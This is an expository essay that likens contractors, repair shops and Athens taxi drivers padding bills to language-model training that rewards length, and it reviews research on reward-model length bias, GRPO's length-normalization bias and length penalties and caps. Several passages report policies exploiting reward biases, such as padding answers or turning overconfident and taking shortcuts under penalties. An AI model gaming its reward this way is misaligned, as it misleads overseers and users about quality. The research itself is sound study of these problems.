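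The model's most important assumption for hourly billing is that a cost-plus seller doesn't gain by spending more, much like a contractor on a fixed fee. A time-and-materials contractor does gain, because the payment for each hour includes profit. If this led to $5,000 of padding in the example, paying by the hour would beat a fixed price only when the buyer expected at least four changes. The argument supports paying for effort when the scope is uncertain, but it gives no reason to include profit in the hourly rate.

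Agencies probably choose hourly rates over cost reimbursement for practical reasons. To reimburse costs, an agency needs a contractor with an adequate accounting system and has to decide which expenses to allow. With an hourly rate, it settles wages, overhead and profit once and then mainly counts hours. This saves real effort on a small repair but is a weaker justification for a contract that runs for years. Under the regulation, officers should avoid extended use of hourly contracts once experience provides a basis for firmer pricing.

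### Computer repairs and insured customers

Government records rarely show how many hours a job needed, so the best measurements of padding come from consumer markets. Economists have studied padding in markets for credence goods, where the seller diagnoses the problem and recommends a solution, and the customer cannot verify the advice. Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives health care and repairs as examples.

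*The effect of priming on fraud* describes two ways to exploit such a customer. Overtreatment is real but unnecessary work, such as replacing an engine that only needs a tune-up. Overcharging is billing for something the seller did not supply. An hourly contractor can pad a bill either way, overtreating by working slowly or adding needless tasks, or overcharging by billing for hours that nobody worked.

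Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) tested computer repair shops in Austria. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), undercover customers took computers with the same fault, a bad memory module, to 61 shops. The customers followed the same script, except that half said they had insurance for the repair.

The average computer repair cost about €70 without insurance and over 80% more with it. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and overbilled working time. The computers were identical, so the insured customers' repairs were no harder. Billing more time for the same job is harder to defend than adding parts, which a shop might call good service to a customer who didn't mind the expense.

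The researchers also asked 15 repair shops to choose among five possible reasons why insured customers paid more. Most chose the answer that insured customers care less about keeping costs down because someone else is paying. The survey was small and asked about other people's motives as much as the respondents' own, but its results fit the experiment.

The insurance made the customer less likely to object to the bill but did not change what a shop could earn from another hour of work. The experiment therefore measures the effect of weaker scrutiny by the buyer, not how much less the shops would have charged for a fixed-price repair. This makes it more relevant to surveillance than to the choice between contract types. Like the insured customer, a contracting officer is spending somebody else's money.

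### Taxi rides in Athens

Taxi fares are a simple form of payment for effort. At the time of the experiments, a daytime ride in Athens cost a fixed €1.19 plus either €0.68 per kilometer or about €0.18 per minute, whichever was more. A driver with a queue of customers would earn the most by finishing each ride quickly and collecting the next fixed charge. But Athens had about 350 taxis per 100,000 people, more than London or New York, and drivers often waited a long time for a passenger, so they could usually earn more by prolonging the ride they had.

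In an earlier experiment by Balafoutas and others, drivers took longer detours when passengers seemed not to know the city. The drivers also overcharged on 11.2% of the rides.

Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, then tested how taxi drivers behave when someone else pays the fare. Two men and two women took 256 rides on eleven routes. They traveled in sets of four, leaving a minute or two apart for the same destination, so that traffic and weather affected them equally. All four told the driver they were not from Athens and asked for a receipt. In each set, one man and one woman added that they needed the receipt so their employer would reimburse them. A GPS logger recorded each route, so the researchers could distinguish detours from false charges.

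Mentioning the employer had no detectable effect on the length of the ride, but it raised the share of passengers who were overcharged from 22.7% to 35.2%. Of the 74 overcharged rides, 53 involved bogus surcharges, such as inflated extras for trips to the airport or the port. In 11, the driver manipulated the meter or used the night rate during the day, and in the other 10, the driver rounded up the fare by more than 5%.

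The effect on the total price was smaller, at 6.7%, and only weakly significant (p = 0.066). Nearly all of the increase in overcharging was among men, whose rate rose from 14.1% to 37.5%. The women's rate was already high and rose by less than two percentage points. *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (2017), a post by Balafoutas on LSE Business Review, gives similar figures for the published version of the study, which covered 400 rides. The overcharging rate was 37% when an employer was paying and 20% otherwise, and the price again rose by 6.7%.

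Drivers had good reason to prefer false charges to detours. The average overcharge on rides paid for by an employer was €3.53. To earn that much from a detour, a driver would have had to add more than five kilometers to an average ride of about 16 and pay for the extra fuel. Passengers whose employers are paying may also mind losing time, even if they don't care about the fare.

Balafoutas and colleagues attribute the employer's higher bill to drivers expecting less resistance from these passengers. Drivers may also have felt more comfortable cheating a company than a person. The researchers reply that this would have led to more detours as well, but that is not very convincing, since a driver who wanted to cheat a company would also find a false surcharge easier than a detour.

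### Hours that nobody worked

A contractor that bills by the hour faces a choice like the taxi driver's. In the earlier example, an unnecessary hour of real work brings in $150, costs $100 and leaves $50 of profit. An invented hour also brings in $150 but costs nothing, so it is three times as profitable until someone discovers it.

In 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation, a defense contractor, would pay $27.45 million to settle allegations that, between 2010 and 2013, it billed the Air Force for hours that employees stationed in the Middle East had not worked. The allegations concerned two contracts for battlefield communications. No court found the company liable, and the settlement doesn't show how common the practice is among contractors.

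Cases like this are about false records. Investigators can compare a timesheet with evidence of where an employee was that day. Proving that an engineer who really worked ten hours could have finished in six would be much harder. Padding by slow work is therefore probably underrepresented in legal cases, so a low number of prosecutions is not good evidence that hourly contractors work efficiently.

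### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The experiments give some support to the idea that scrutiny by a buyer who cares about the cost limits overcharging. Both the repair shops and the taxi drivers charged more when they had reason to think nobody would question the bill. But caring about the cost did not fully protect buyers. Drivers still overcharged passengers who did not mention an employer on more than a fifth of their rides, because those passengers did not know the city or its prices.

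The longer detours in the earlier taxi experiment suggest that knowledge protects the buyer too. This gives an agency a reason to choose supervisors who have done similar work and can judge how long it should take. None of these experiments tested government surveillance, and an official who only checks that the timesheets add up may achieve much less than an informed customer.

Records and penalties did not prevent overcharging in Athens either. Drivers overcharged on 28.9% of the 256 rides, even though every taxi had a cash register that was connected to the meter and printed a receipt. Passengers could legally refuse to pay without a receipt, and a driver reported for fraud could in principle lose the taxi license. Overcharging might have been worse without these rules, but the experiment had no comparison group without receipts to test this.

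A ceiling price limits the agency's losses unless the agency raises it. It is an open question whether the ceiling also reduces padding below that limit. An auditor could look for evidence by checking whether final bills cluster just under their ceilings and whether similar jobs take longer when the ceiling is higher.

The written findings and senior approvals may lead agencies to sign fewer hourly contracts, but they don't change what a contractor earns by padding hours once a contract is in force. The White House order also requires each agency to review its ten largest contracts that are not fixed-price, and to report twice a year on the number and value of the non-fixed-price contracts it approves. These reports will show how much the government buys this way, but not how many of the hours were necessary.

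LSE Business Review suggests that employers instead run their own cars and pay the drivers a fixed wage. The War Department similarly replaced its land agents on commission with salaried staff. A salaried driver gains nothing from a false surcharge or a detour, but has little reason to hurry. The taxi experiments did not test whether employers would save money overall.

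## Reward models that score longer answers higher

Like the taxi passengers in Athens, people who rate AI answers often cannot tell how much of what they received was necessary. If they tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model learns that preference from their choices, and training passes it on to the policy. Length bias is the tendency to score a longer answer differently, usually higher, when its quality is the same as a shorter one's.

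### How a preference becomes a reward

A reward model has to turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into a score for every answer. Developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It assumes that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each should win half the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

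Suppose that two answers are equally good, that one is 100 tokens longer, and that raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. The formula fits these choices when the longer answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 units, higher. Each extra token therefore adds about 0.004 units, which is the value of b in the earlier formula for reward.

Training can greatly amplify this mild preference if β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is small. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained policy writes the longer one 60% of the time, just as often as raters chose it. If β is 0.1 instead, the longer answer becomes about 58 times as likely as the shorter one, and the policy writes it 98% of the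 time.

### How much of the improvement was length

In 2023 many researchers knew that this kind of training made answers longer, but most treated it as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement depended on the added length. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has general questions, with preferences from human raters. Stack has technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, with preferences based on users' votes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model was told to write one good reply and one bad one, so no one had to rate them.

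| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

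The raters' preference for length was weakest in WebGPT, yet the WebGPT reward model had the strongest correlation between length and score. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training and found a likely reason. The models learned little from most pairs, and when they made confident predictions, including wrong ones, they usually favored the longer answer. Length is much easier to learn than quality from a few thousand comparisons.

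To find the share of the gain due to length, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They attributed the rest of the gain to the shift toward longer answers. The share for Stack may be low because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

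R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The reward rises with each token up to the target and falls beyond it, much like an hourly contract with a ceiling price. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the real reward model.

Training for length also changed the answers in other ways. When the researchers kept the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer on average than those of the length-trained policies. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out easy ways to add words, such as repetition, and so pushed the policy toward fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies' win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

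Language models judged all these win rates in place of human raters, and they may favor length too. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward models did little better than a word count by a common measure of progress, but not that length makes answers better.

### When the longer answer is better

Raters may prefer long answers because those answers contain more information. Someone who asks why a program crashes may need the cause, the fix and a warning about what else the fix will change. In that case, a reward model should score an answer with all three higher than a shorter one that leaves some out.

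Some evidence supports this objection. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bu and others of two methods for removing the preference for length. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favored the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues discarded WebGPT pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Part of that drop may come from having less training data.

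The objection also limits what the bins can show, because the method attributes the whole gain to length even when a policy moves from short answers to longer, more informative ones. The 98% for WebGPT does not measure padding, since some of the extra words may have been useful.

A cleaner test keeps the content of an answer fixed and changes only its length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with grade-school math problems in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem, they collected a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. A language model then rewrote the correct solution to be much wordier with the same answer, averaging 477 words. Five reward models chose between the incorrect solution and one of the two correct versions. A reward model that scored only correctness would pick the correct solution equally often with either version.

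| Reward model | Chose the concise correct solution | Chose the verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model, DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It reached 83.7% only because the correct solution had become the longer one. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

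Longer answers don't always score higher, but the newer reward models don't penalize length in general either. On open-ended prompts, three of the four gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. Only the AllenAI model gave longer answers slightly lower scores, with a correlation of −0.06. The same reward model can therefore reward length on one kind of task and penalize it on another, so a developer who measures b on math problems may learn little about its value in conversation.

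A negative b, like a fixed price, rewards a policy for leaving out useful work as well as padding. Some penalty for the wordy solutions is reasonable, since most readers would not want a simple calculation stretched over 477 words. But the AllenAI model scored a wrong answer above a verbose correct one 44% of the time.

### Training against a GPT-5 judge

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies, each trained with a different way of scoring answers. For the first, GPT-5 acted as the judge and scored every answer. For the second, which used the RLAR method, an AI agent picked or wrote a suitable scoring tool for each task, such as a program that checks the result of a calculation. The third was trained on scoring rules that the researchers had chosen by hand.

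The judge-trained policies wrote the most. Their answers were 43% longer than the RLAR policy's when training started from Llama-3.1-8B, and 48% longer when it started from Qwen3-8B. Feng and colleagues put the difference at 30%, which is closer to how much shorter the RLAR answers were than the judge-trained ones. The judge-trained policies also wrote about a third more than the models they started from, and more than twice as much as the policies trained on the hand-chosen rules.

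The extra words did little to improve results that a program could check, and each policy did best on tests that resembled its training. Across six math and coding tests on two starting models, the RLAR policy did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The judge-trained policies did better in conversation, but GPT-5 also graded that test. In translation, the judge-trained policies did better when GPT-5 graded, while RLAR did better on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. BLEU isn't neutral either, because the RLAR agent could use measures like it in its own scoring tools.

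This comparison shows that training with a far stronger grader than those of 2023 can still make answers longer without improving results on checkable tasks. It cannot show how much an extra word raises the score GPT-5 gives, because it changed the whole reward.

The same experiments fit the finding that newer reward models don't always favor length. Policies trained against Skywork-Llama-8B wrote 4% less than the starting Llama model and 21% less than the starting Qwen model. Their shorter answers don't show that the reward was good, because the policies also did far worse on grade-school math. The Qwen policy did worse because it put its answers in the wrong format.

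### Correcting a leaderboard for length

The AlpacaEval test compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A version of GPT-4 judges each pair, and the model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change that score. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

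Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a statistical model to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction)

The logistic function turns a number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term measures how good the model is overall, and the last measures how hard the instruction is for it. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its usual spread, and φ is the weight the judge gives length. Because tanh flattens out, a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. To correct the score, the researchers set d to zero and recalculate.

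Suppose the model term is −0.4 on a typical instruction, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The sum is 0.2, which gives a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so the model looked better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

With the correction, the baseline's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when the researchers changed its instructions about length. One version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model whose answers were more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models with preference training dropped the most places in the ranking, which suggests that some of them had benefited from the judge's bias.

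The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from unnamed models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also prefer longer answers, so agreement with their votes doesn't prove that a ranking is free of length bias. If the improvement is real, it suggests that the GPT-4 judge favored longer answers more than the voters did.

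The correction creates a new way to inflate scores. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and kept only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The statistical model attributed the losses to shortness, and the corrected win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the length term can explain brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the 3.7% that the answers' quality justified. The correction may also underrate a model whose long answers win because they contain more, by attributing some of that success to length.

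### Correcting the reward itself

Developers have to change the reward to change what a policy learns, since correcting a leaderboard doesn't affect training. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for each token. Singhal and colleagues tried this, and training failed in two of their three settings. In the third, RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without it.

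The one clear success came from balancing the Stack preference pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before any preference training, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. On RLCD, balancing left a correlation of 0.62 between length and reward, and the policy lost most of its comparisons. Balancing can remove the average advantage of longer answers, but length may still be the easiest feature for a reward model to learn.

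Later methods change how the reward model learns or adjust its scores afterward. The 2025 paper *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a training method that reduced the correlation between length and score only from 0.533 to 0.468, which was still the lowest among the methods it compared.

The method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* seems more thorough. It fits a curve to scores and lengths across many answers and subtracts the curve from each score. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, while training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three of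 the models the correlation changed from positive to negative.

Correcting for length by subtracting a straight-line fit can create a bias against longer answers where there was none. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to each of two answers to an easy question, of 100 and 200 tokens, and 5 points to each of two answers to a hard question, of 500 and 600 tokens. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but a straight line fitted to all four scores rises by about 0.0094 points per token. Subtracting that line leaves the longer answer in each pair almost a full point below the shorter one.

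Fein and colleagues correct the reward model from the inside. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before it computes a score. The researchers average these lists for verbose solutions and for concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that stands for length. They then remove the part of each list that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the list for one answer, and p is the length direction, scaled to a norm of 1. With this change, the AllenAI model chose the verbose correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and did no worse with concise ones. The older DeBERTa model fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because it had relied almost entirely on length.

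The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to new math problems. On average, 62.1% of the picks were correct without correction, 62.8% with the internal correction and 61.2% with the fitted curve. These differences are small, and most of the gain came from DeBERTa. Fein and Lamparth, who led both papers, were comparing their own method with a rival. They used the rival's default setting, as its developers had, rather than adjusting it to each reward model.

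### When removing one bias feeds another

Features other than length can also raise a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as possible sources of bias. If a developer stops rewarding length, training may push the policy toward other features that the reward model still rewards. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

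They tested it by training a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B with a penalty on length:

R′ = R − λ × tokens / 100

They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
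| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have considered it a success. But the policy also got more trivia questions wrong and expressed more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both.

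Lamparth and colleagues explain this by the tokens that hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" use and the lower scores that reward models already give them. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding such a phrase to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping the hedge. This explanation is plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model's bias toward confident answers drove the change.

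A shift toward confident wording also explains only part of the damage. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the change came from the fall in accuracy. The penalty may have been too strong. Unpenalized training had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, while the larger penalty cut it to 22 tokens below its starting length. There was little padding to remove, so the policy may have lost something useful instead. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

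A simplified mathematical model in the same paper shows when a correction helps and when it hurts. A reward model adds up three features of an answer, namely length, confidence and quality, and only quality has real value. Each feature has the same weight and the same spread. If the developer removes length from the reward, the average quality of the trained policy's answers changes by

−ρ / β

where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the reference model's answers and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. With β at 1 and ρ at 0.3, quality falls by 0.3 standard deviations. With ρ at −0.3, it rises by the same amount. Removing the payment for length is therefore harmful when longer answers tend to be better and helpful when they tend to be worse.

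The same rule applies to confidence. If longer answers are usually less confident, because hedges add words, then removing the reward for length makes answers more confident. Confidence moved in that direction in the experiment.

These correlations depend on the model the developer will train, so a test on a fixed set of other models' answers cannot reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same test results are compatible with a successful correction, a harmful substitution or just a loss of quality. They therefore recommend using the corrected reward to train, or select answers from, at least two different starting models, and measuring confidence and agreement with the user as well as length and correctness.

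None of the 30 published corrections for length bias in the survey came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, though this doesn't mean they all failed. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. Twelve of the others reported better results from the policy itself but measured too few of its other habits to show what else had changed. The direct evidence that a length penalty causes substitution comes mainly from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

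## Longer reasoning from reinforcement learning on checked answers

Developers can avoid a grader's bias toward long answers by using scores that don't depend on the grader's opinion. On a math problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution and score it 1 or 0, however long the response is. Developers use such scores to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

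Outputs can still grow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote longer answers as training went on. Part of this growth may have come from the way the training method divides credit among tokens, though many researchers took it as a sign of better reasoning, such as the model checking its own work.

### How GRPO divides credit

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and a program scores each one. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

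A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A is the answer's advantage. If four of eight answers are right, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative.

Standard GRPO also divides each answer's update by the answer's length. This uneven division of credit, mentioned earlier, favors longer answers among wrong ones and shorter answers among right ones.

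| Answer length | Push per token if wrong (A = −1) | Push per token if right (A = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| 5,000 tokens | −0.0002 | +0.0002 |

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that these two effects roughly cancel in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in a related method, GSPO. If so, the division would lengthen answers mainly when a policy gets most of its questions wrong.

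### Dr. GRPO

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the growth in answer length came from dividing each update by the answer's length. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides every update by the same constant, such as the maximum length allowed. A token in a wrong answer then gets the same penalty whether the answer has 500 tokens or 5,000.

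Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It triples the advantages when one answer in eight is right, but only doubles them when half are.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on competition math with each method. Under both methods, answers grew longer at first as scores improved. When the improvement slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five math tests, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO without losing accuracy. The early growth can't all be due to the bias, since it also occurred under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't have the bias. The later growth under GRPO looks much more like padding.

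Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school math contest, a record for a model of its size. Training took 27 hours on eight graphics processors. This result shows that the corrected method can train a strong model with little computation. It does not show that the correction raised accuracy, because the result includes no comparison with the same model trained by GRPO.

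The bias also appeared outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, and found that all five divided by answer length even though PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, where every block of text has the same length and dividing does no harm. If so, the developers unintentionally favored long wrong answers.

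According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the divisions, as Dr. GRPO does, reduces the biases but makes the updates noisier.

### Length that climbs while accuracy stays flat

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, gives the warning sign as a gradual rise in response length while accuracy stays flat. One chapter recommends Dr. GRPO's correction for this.

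A later chapter blames a different rule, which averages the update over all the tokens in a batch. It recommends averaging within each answer first, but that is the same division by length that Liu and colleagues identified as the problem. The chapter argues that a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token, which is true when each answer has its own average but not when every token in the batch has equal weight. The chapter has no figures comparing the two rules, and the analysis by Liu and colleagues is more convincing.

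*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that batch-wide averaging has its own bias. If wrong answers are longer than right ones, they supply more of the tokens, so training puts more weight on discouraging failures than on encouraging successes. Wrong answers often are longer, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that they were much longer when GRPO trained a small Qwen3 model.

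### Penalties on length

Even an unbiased method leaves the computing free to the policy, so many developers charge it for its tokens. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) gives the simplest formula:

R = correct − λ × tokens

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and λ is the penalty per token. If the penalty is too high, the policy can get more reward from short wrong answers than from longer correct ones.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows this happening to a small Llama model with λ at 0.005. After 50 training steps, its average answer to grade-school math problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward under the formula still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. With λ at 0.001, the same changes in length and accuracy would have lowered the reward.

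A natural remedy is to charge only for right answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) writes this as

R = 1 − γ × tokens if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

where γ is again a price per token. A short wrong answer now earns nothing for being short. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity in right answers only with rewarding it in all answers. The first version gave both higher accuracy and shorter answers.

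In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of penalty on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They credit Yuan and others, in *Shorten After You're Right* (2025), with showing that penalizing only right answers makes training more stable. But Lee and colleagues' results on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, show that this isn't always enough.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
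|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short right answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short right answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus for short right answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The penalty on all answers probably did so much damage because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. When every answer in a group is wrong, the scores differ only by length, and the division magnifies any difference. In a group of two wrong answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 1,010, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. Lowering the penalty doesn't help, because the division cancels out the reduction. Dr. GRPO drops this division and should avoid the problem, but Lee and colleagues tested only standard GRPO.

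They also found that training collapsed when length had a weight of only 0.01 in the scores of wrong answers. This result is harder to interpret because the formula they print for that test penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, while their explanation requires the opposite. The run also declined in almost the same way as the second run with no length term for wrong answers, so chance may partly explain the collapse.

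During training, the adaptive version raises the bonus for brevity by 2% at each step while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more over 100 steps. It also compares the length of each answer with that of the policy's recent correct answers instead of a fixed maximum. This changing baseline resembles an incentive fee whose target changes with experience.

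### When a penalty discourages right answers

A length penalty on right answers can also go wrong because GRPO compares answers with each other. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a reward that gave 1 to right answers no longer than the median right answer in their group, 0.5 to longer right answers and 0 to wrong ones. If four of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.375, so training encourages a long right answer, which scores above average. If all eight are right, the average is 0.75, and training discourages the same answer. Training starts to discourage long right answers once more than two-thirds of the group's answers are right.

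In a model trained on math and science, this made valid solutions of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens less likely, and performance declined. The proposed correction sets the advantage of a correct answer to zero if it would otherwise be negative. The developers had already finished training the model and did not retrain it with the correction.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favors discounting, which multiplies the reward by a number slightly below 1 for each token. With a factor of 0.9999, a right answer gets a reward of about 0.90 at 1,000 tokens and 0.61 at 5,000, while a wrong one gets zero at any length. The factor has to suit the problem. At 0.999, a right answer of 5,000 tokens would get less than 0.01, so training would treat it almost like a wrong one.

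The method in *Correct Concise and Complete Multistage Training for Adaptive Reasoning* comes closest to penalizing padding alone, because it penalizes only the tokens after the first correct answer. But the policy doesn't have access to the training program's check of the answer, so if it learns to stop at its first answer, it may also lose the chance to catch a mistake.

Penalties can also change other behavior. Lamparth and colleagues found that a penalty on a learned reward made a policy overconfident. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models took more shortcuts after training with length penalties on math. It also reports that their written reasoning became more faithful, meaning that it better reflected what had led to their answers, and that the gain was larger where the reasoning had shrunk more. The post has no explanation for this.

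### Caps on length

A hard cap cuts off any answer that reaches a set number of tokens, and an unfinished answer usually scores zero. Like the ceiling price in a time-and-materials contract, the cap limits the total but does not penalize padding below it.

A cap may still shorten answers that would have fit. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, training on correctness alone cut the average answer by 26%. Training capped reasoning at 8,192 tokens, and the model's answers to the hardest MATH-500 problems had averaged 8,404 before training, so the model could get more reward by finishing sooner. GRPO's bias toward short correct answers may also have contributed, since most of the answers were correct.

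*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) makes several problems share one token limit, so extra reasoning on one leaves less room for the others. A contractor with other customers waiting has a similar reason not to pad a job. As a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way, its average accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509, while the combined length of its answers fell from 6,867 tokens to 5,034. This single run doesn't separate the effect of the shared limit from the ordinary effects of training, but the incentive is better than under a separate limit for each problem, where tokens saved on one can't be used on another.

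An exact length target works less well than a length cap. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for approaching a set length can repeat itself to reach it.

### Do harder problems need longer reasoning?

The main objection to penalties and caps is that long reasoning is often necessary. In the data behind *The Halt Vector* (2026), right answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. If a right answer earned one point and each token carried a penalty of 0.0001 points, the average penalty would be about 0.23 points for the easy answers and 0.74 for the hard ones. A policy with a 70% chance of solving a hard problem would then score higher on average by giving up at once.

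*The Halt Vector* tested a separate limit on reasoning length for each problem, based on the lengths of the model's earlier correct answers to that problem. On a set of contest problems, the best version shortened reasoning by 4.5%, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.0%. A uniform penalty shortened reasoning by 5.9%, but accuracy fell to 80.3%. The differences are small, but they favor limits that depend on the problem.

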